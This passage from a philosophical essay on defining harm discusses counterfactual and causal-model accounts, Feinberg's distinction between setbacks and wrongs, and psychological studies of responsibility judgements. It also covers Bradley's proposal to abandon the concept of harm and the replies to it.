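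Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, defends the counterfactual account without any default. One of his arguments, as De Villiers-Botha explains it, is that only events can be harmful and not giving someone money isn't an event. So if Batman has $100 in his pocket and does nothing, no harm occurs. She objects that this works only if Batman never thinks of giving, because deciding against it would be an event. The argument then implies that Batman does less harm the less he thinks about other people, and that he doesn't harm a drowning Robin if it never occurs to him to help. It also fails in a causal model, because the model represents not giving as one value of a variable.

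Premise 5 depends on what the definition is for. Tahzib quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*. Raz held that "causing harm" is a normative concept whose meaning comes from the moral theory around it. If he is right, no correct definition could meet the amorality requirement, and a default that contains moral judgements accurately describes the concept. But then we could no longer use harm to settle moral disputes. Suppose a man gambles away money he would have spent on holidays for his children. Whether Mill's principle lets the state stop him depends on whether he harms them or only fails to benefit them. On a moralised default, this depends on what parents owe their children, which the two sides may already disagree about.

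Beckers and colleagues reply that reasonable people can disagree about defaults, and that a model shows exactly where they disagree. Writing down a default also commits people to using it consistently. The hospital that compared a missed tumour only with outcomes possible under its policy would have to do the same for every other injury under that policy, including a surgical robot's cut to a healthy patient's artery. It may then prefer another default. This is an advantage, but it doesn't answer the objection that the definitions can't settle who is right about the waiter. They show only that the dispute concerns his default. The objection therefore holds against anyone who hopes to derive duties from facts about harm, but not against a court that already has a view of the duties and wants to calculate the loss.

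### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Suppose someone enters your house while you are away, takes a nap and leaves no trace. Or suppose a neighbour promises to water your plants and doesn't bother, but it rains and the plants thrive. You are just as well off as you would otherwise have been, so neither case counts as harm under any of the definitions based on well-being. Most people would still say that the intruder and the neighbour wronged you.

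The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two things that people call harm, setbacks to someone's interests and wrongs. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* quotes him as saying that one person wrongs another when his unjustifiable and inexcusable conduct violates the other's right. A theft is usually both, but losing customers to a better shop is only a setback, and the nap is only a wrong. For the purposes of Mill's principle, Feinberg counted something as a harm only if it was both a setback and a wrong.

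Rabenberg applies the same distinction to the billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. He thinks a theft would affect whether she was wronged, but not whether she was harmed. He also accepts that redistributing wealth harms the rich, but adds that the harm may be justified. If harm is just a setback, the definitions are right to ignore the nap, and developing a theory of wrongs is a separate task.

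Someone who wants to treat every moral complaint as a complaint about a change could instead describe the state more fully, for example by changing the theory of well-being. Johansson and Risberg describe a theory on which an event is bad for a person if it happens while she desires that it not happen. If Robin strongly desires not to wear synthetic fibres, wearing them harms him even if it has no further effects. On this theory the nap harms you if you want nobody to enter your house. But frustrating a desire is different from violating a right. A shopkeeper may want just as strongly that no rival open next door, and a rival who opens there doesn't wrong him. And even if you didn't care who slept in your house, the intruder would still be there without permission.

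Another way is to put the wrong itself into the model. Let $E$ be 1 if someone enters the house, $C$ be 1 if the owner has consented, and $W$ be 1 if the entry wrongs her. Then

$$W=\min(E,\,1-C).$$

With $C=0$, entering changes $W$ from 0 to 1, so the wrong is formally an induced change. A state can include consent, since whether someone gave permission is an ordinary fact. But the equation for $W$ depends on who has a right to exclude whom, which can't be determined by observing people walking about. If the land were a public footpath, for example, $W$ would be 0 whatever the values of $E$ and $C$. The model can record a theory of rights in this equation, but the modeller has to get that theory from elsewhere.

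If the wrong counts as a loss of utility, a benefit can also outweigh it. Suppose $W=1$ lowers the owner's utility by 0.01, and the intruder mends a dripping tap, which raises it by 0.02. Overall, he has benefited her by 0.01, but mending the tap doesn't give him a right to be there. If we avoid this problem by keeping $W$ separate from utility, the model represents a violated right alongside an improvement in well-being, which is Feinberg's distinction again.

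Some wrongs may not show up in the resulting state. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* considers a drunk driver who narrowly misses someone who never notices. A measure of expected harm can count the risk beforehand, but once the car has passed, the victim is the same as before. On a contractualist account the article mentions, you wrong someone when you fail to treat her as a person to whom you owe a justification. If that is right, the wrong lies in how the driver treated her. We could add his attitude to the description of the world, but it isn't a change to her well-being, beliefs, preferences or options.

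### What people's judgements can show

Psychologists have compared formal models with people's judgements. In 2013, David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan proposed a model of how people divide responsibility within a group. In the model, a person's responsibility depends on how close they came to making the difference, an idea taken from Chockler and Halpern, and on how important they seemed before anyone acted. They reported that an experiment varying both factors supported the model.

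A change that raises one of the two factors can lower the other. Suppose both members of a two-person team fail at their tasks, and the team loses. If one success would have been enough, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each member, because either could have changed the result alone. If the team needed both successes, the degree is only 1/2 for each, because the other member would have had to succeed too. But before the game, each member seemed more important in the team that needed both. The degree doesn't reflect that importance, so if people consider it when they judge responsibility, the degree can't explain their judgements by itself.

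In *Moral Dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues propose that people judge harming and helping by using an intuitive understanding of physics and causes to infer what an agent wanted. If a driver crosses three lanes to hit a pedestrian, for example, his route suggests that he meant to. They say their model predicts the pattern of earlier findings and gives numerical predictions for new scenarios. Intentions are central to their account, but the definitions of harm leave them out. This is some support for keeping harm and blame separate, since a model of moral judgement seems to need information that a model of harm doesn't.

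A close fit to people's ratings can be weak evidence for a particular definition. Mr B can win a vote among eleven people by six different margins, from 6–5 to 11–0. As the margin grows, Chockler and Halpern's degree for each of his voters falls from 1 to 1/6, and the Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/11. The two measures correlate at about 0.95 across these outcomes, so ratings that matched one perfectly would still fit the other closely. An experimenter could distinguish between the measures by varying the number of people who must all turn a key, which changes the Shapley value but not Chockler and Halpern's degree.

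Even with well-chosen cases, a good fit shows what affects people's use of a word, not whether they are right to use it that way. Johansson and Risberg report Bradley's suggestion that our judgements of harm are "muddied by moralizing", meaning that we are more likely to call an act harmful if we think it wrong. Rabenberg's billionaire could test this. One group would read that she lost the thousand dollars by accident, and another that someone stole it, with the same effect on her life. If the second group rated the harm as greater, a model that fitted the ratings would have to include the moralising. It would then do well on extensional adequacy and badly on amorality, and we couldn't tell from the data which requirement to relax.

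### Whether to drop the concept

Bradley concludes that moral theorists should abandon the concept of harm, which he calls a "Frankensteinian jumble", just as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once believed burning things released. According to Johansson and Risberg, he doesn't deny that we have reasons to avoid what we call harming people. He thinks we should state those reasons in other terms, because every tidy account of harm faces serious counterexamples and moralising helps to explain why a good account has been hard to find.

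Johansson and Risberg answer that the failure of the existing accounts doesn't show that harm is a jumble of unrelated things. Some of the counterexamples count against that view. If the counterfactual account wrongly classifies the golf clubs case as harm, adding further ways to be harmful would only make it classify more cases as harm. They also argue that moralising helps someone seeking a definition, because it gives her a reason to disregard judgements that conflict with the definition. That is true only if she can identify the moralised judgements independently. Otherwise she could dismiss any counterexample as moralising.

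Their account also shows that a concept can be simple without being fundamental. Adversely affecting someone can matter in ethics even if it plays no role in metaphysics, as pain would. But the account still leaves disputed cases to the reader's judgement.

In *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, Folland (2025) examines several arguments for scepticism, including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and concludes that none makes a good case. De Villiers-Botha thinks that the counterfactual account fails, but doesn't necessarily agree that we should abandon the concept. Alastair Norcross, who makes harm relative to context, takes a middle position by keeping the concept without treating it as fundamental. In *Harm, context, blame, and significance*, he similarly treats blame and responsibility as derivative but still important.

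Bradley could replace the concept of harm with the comparisons used in the formal definitions. The patient whose treatment left her at a well-being of 4 is 2 below her earlier level, 2 above where no treatment would have left her and 1 below where standard care would have left her. Someone could report this without using the word "harm" and leave out no fact about her well-being. Nobody would have to decide which comparison determines whether she was harmed.

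A rule that refers to one of these numbers still requires a decision about which one to use. Private law settles this by comparing the claimant's position with the one she would have been in without the wrong. Doctors who pledge to do no harm have no such agreed comparison. If they gave up the word "harm", they would have to promise not to leave a patient worse off than some particular alternative would have. A doctor who promised only to do better than no treatment could then give our patient the inferior treatment without breaking the promise.
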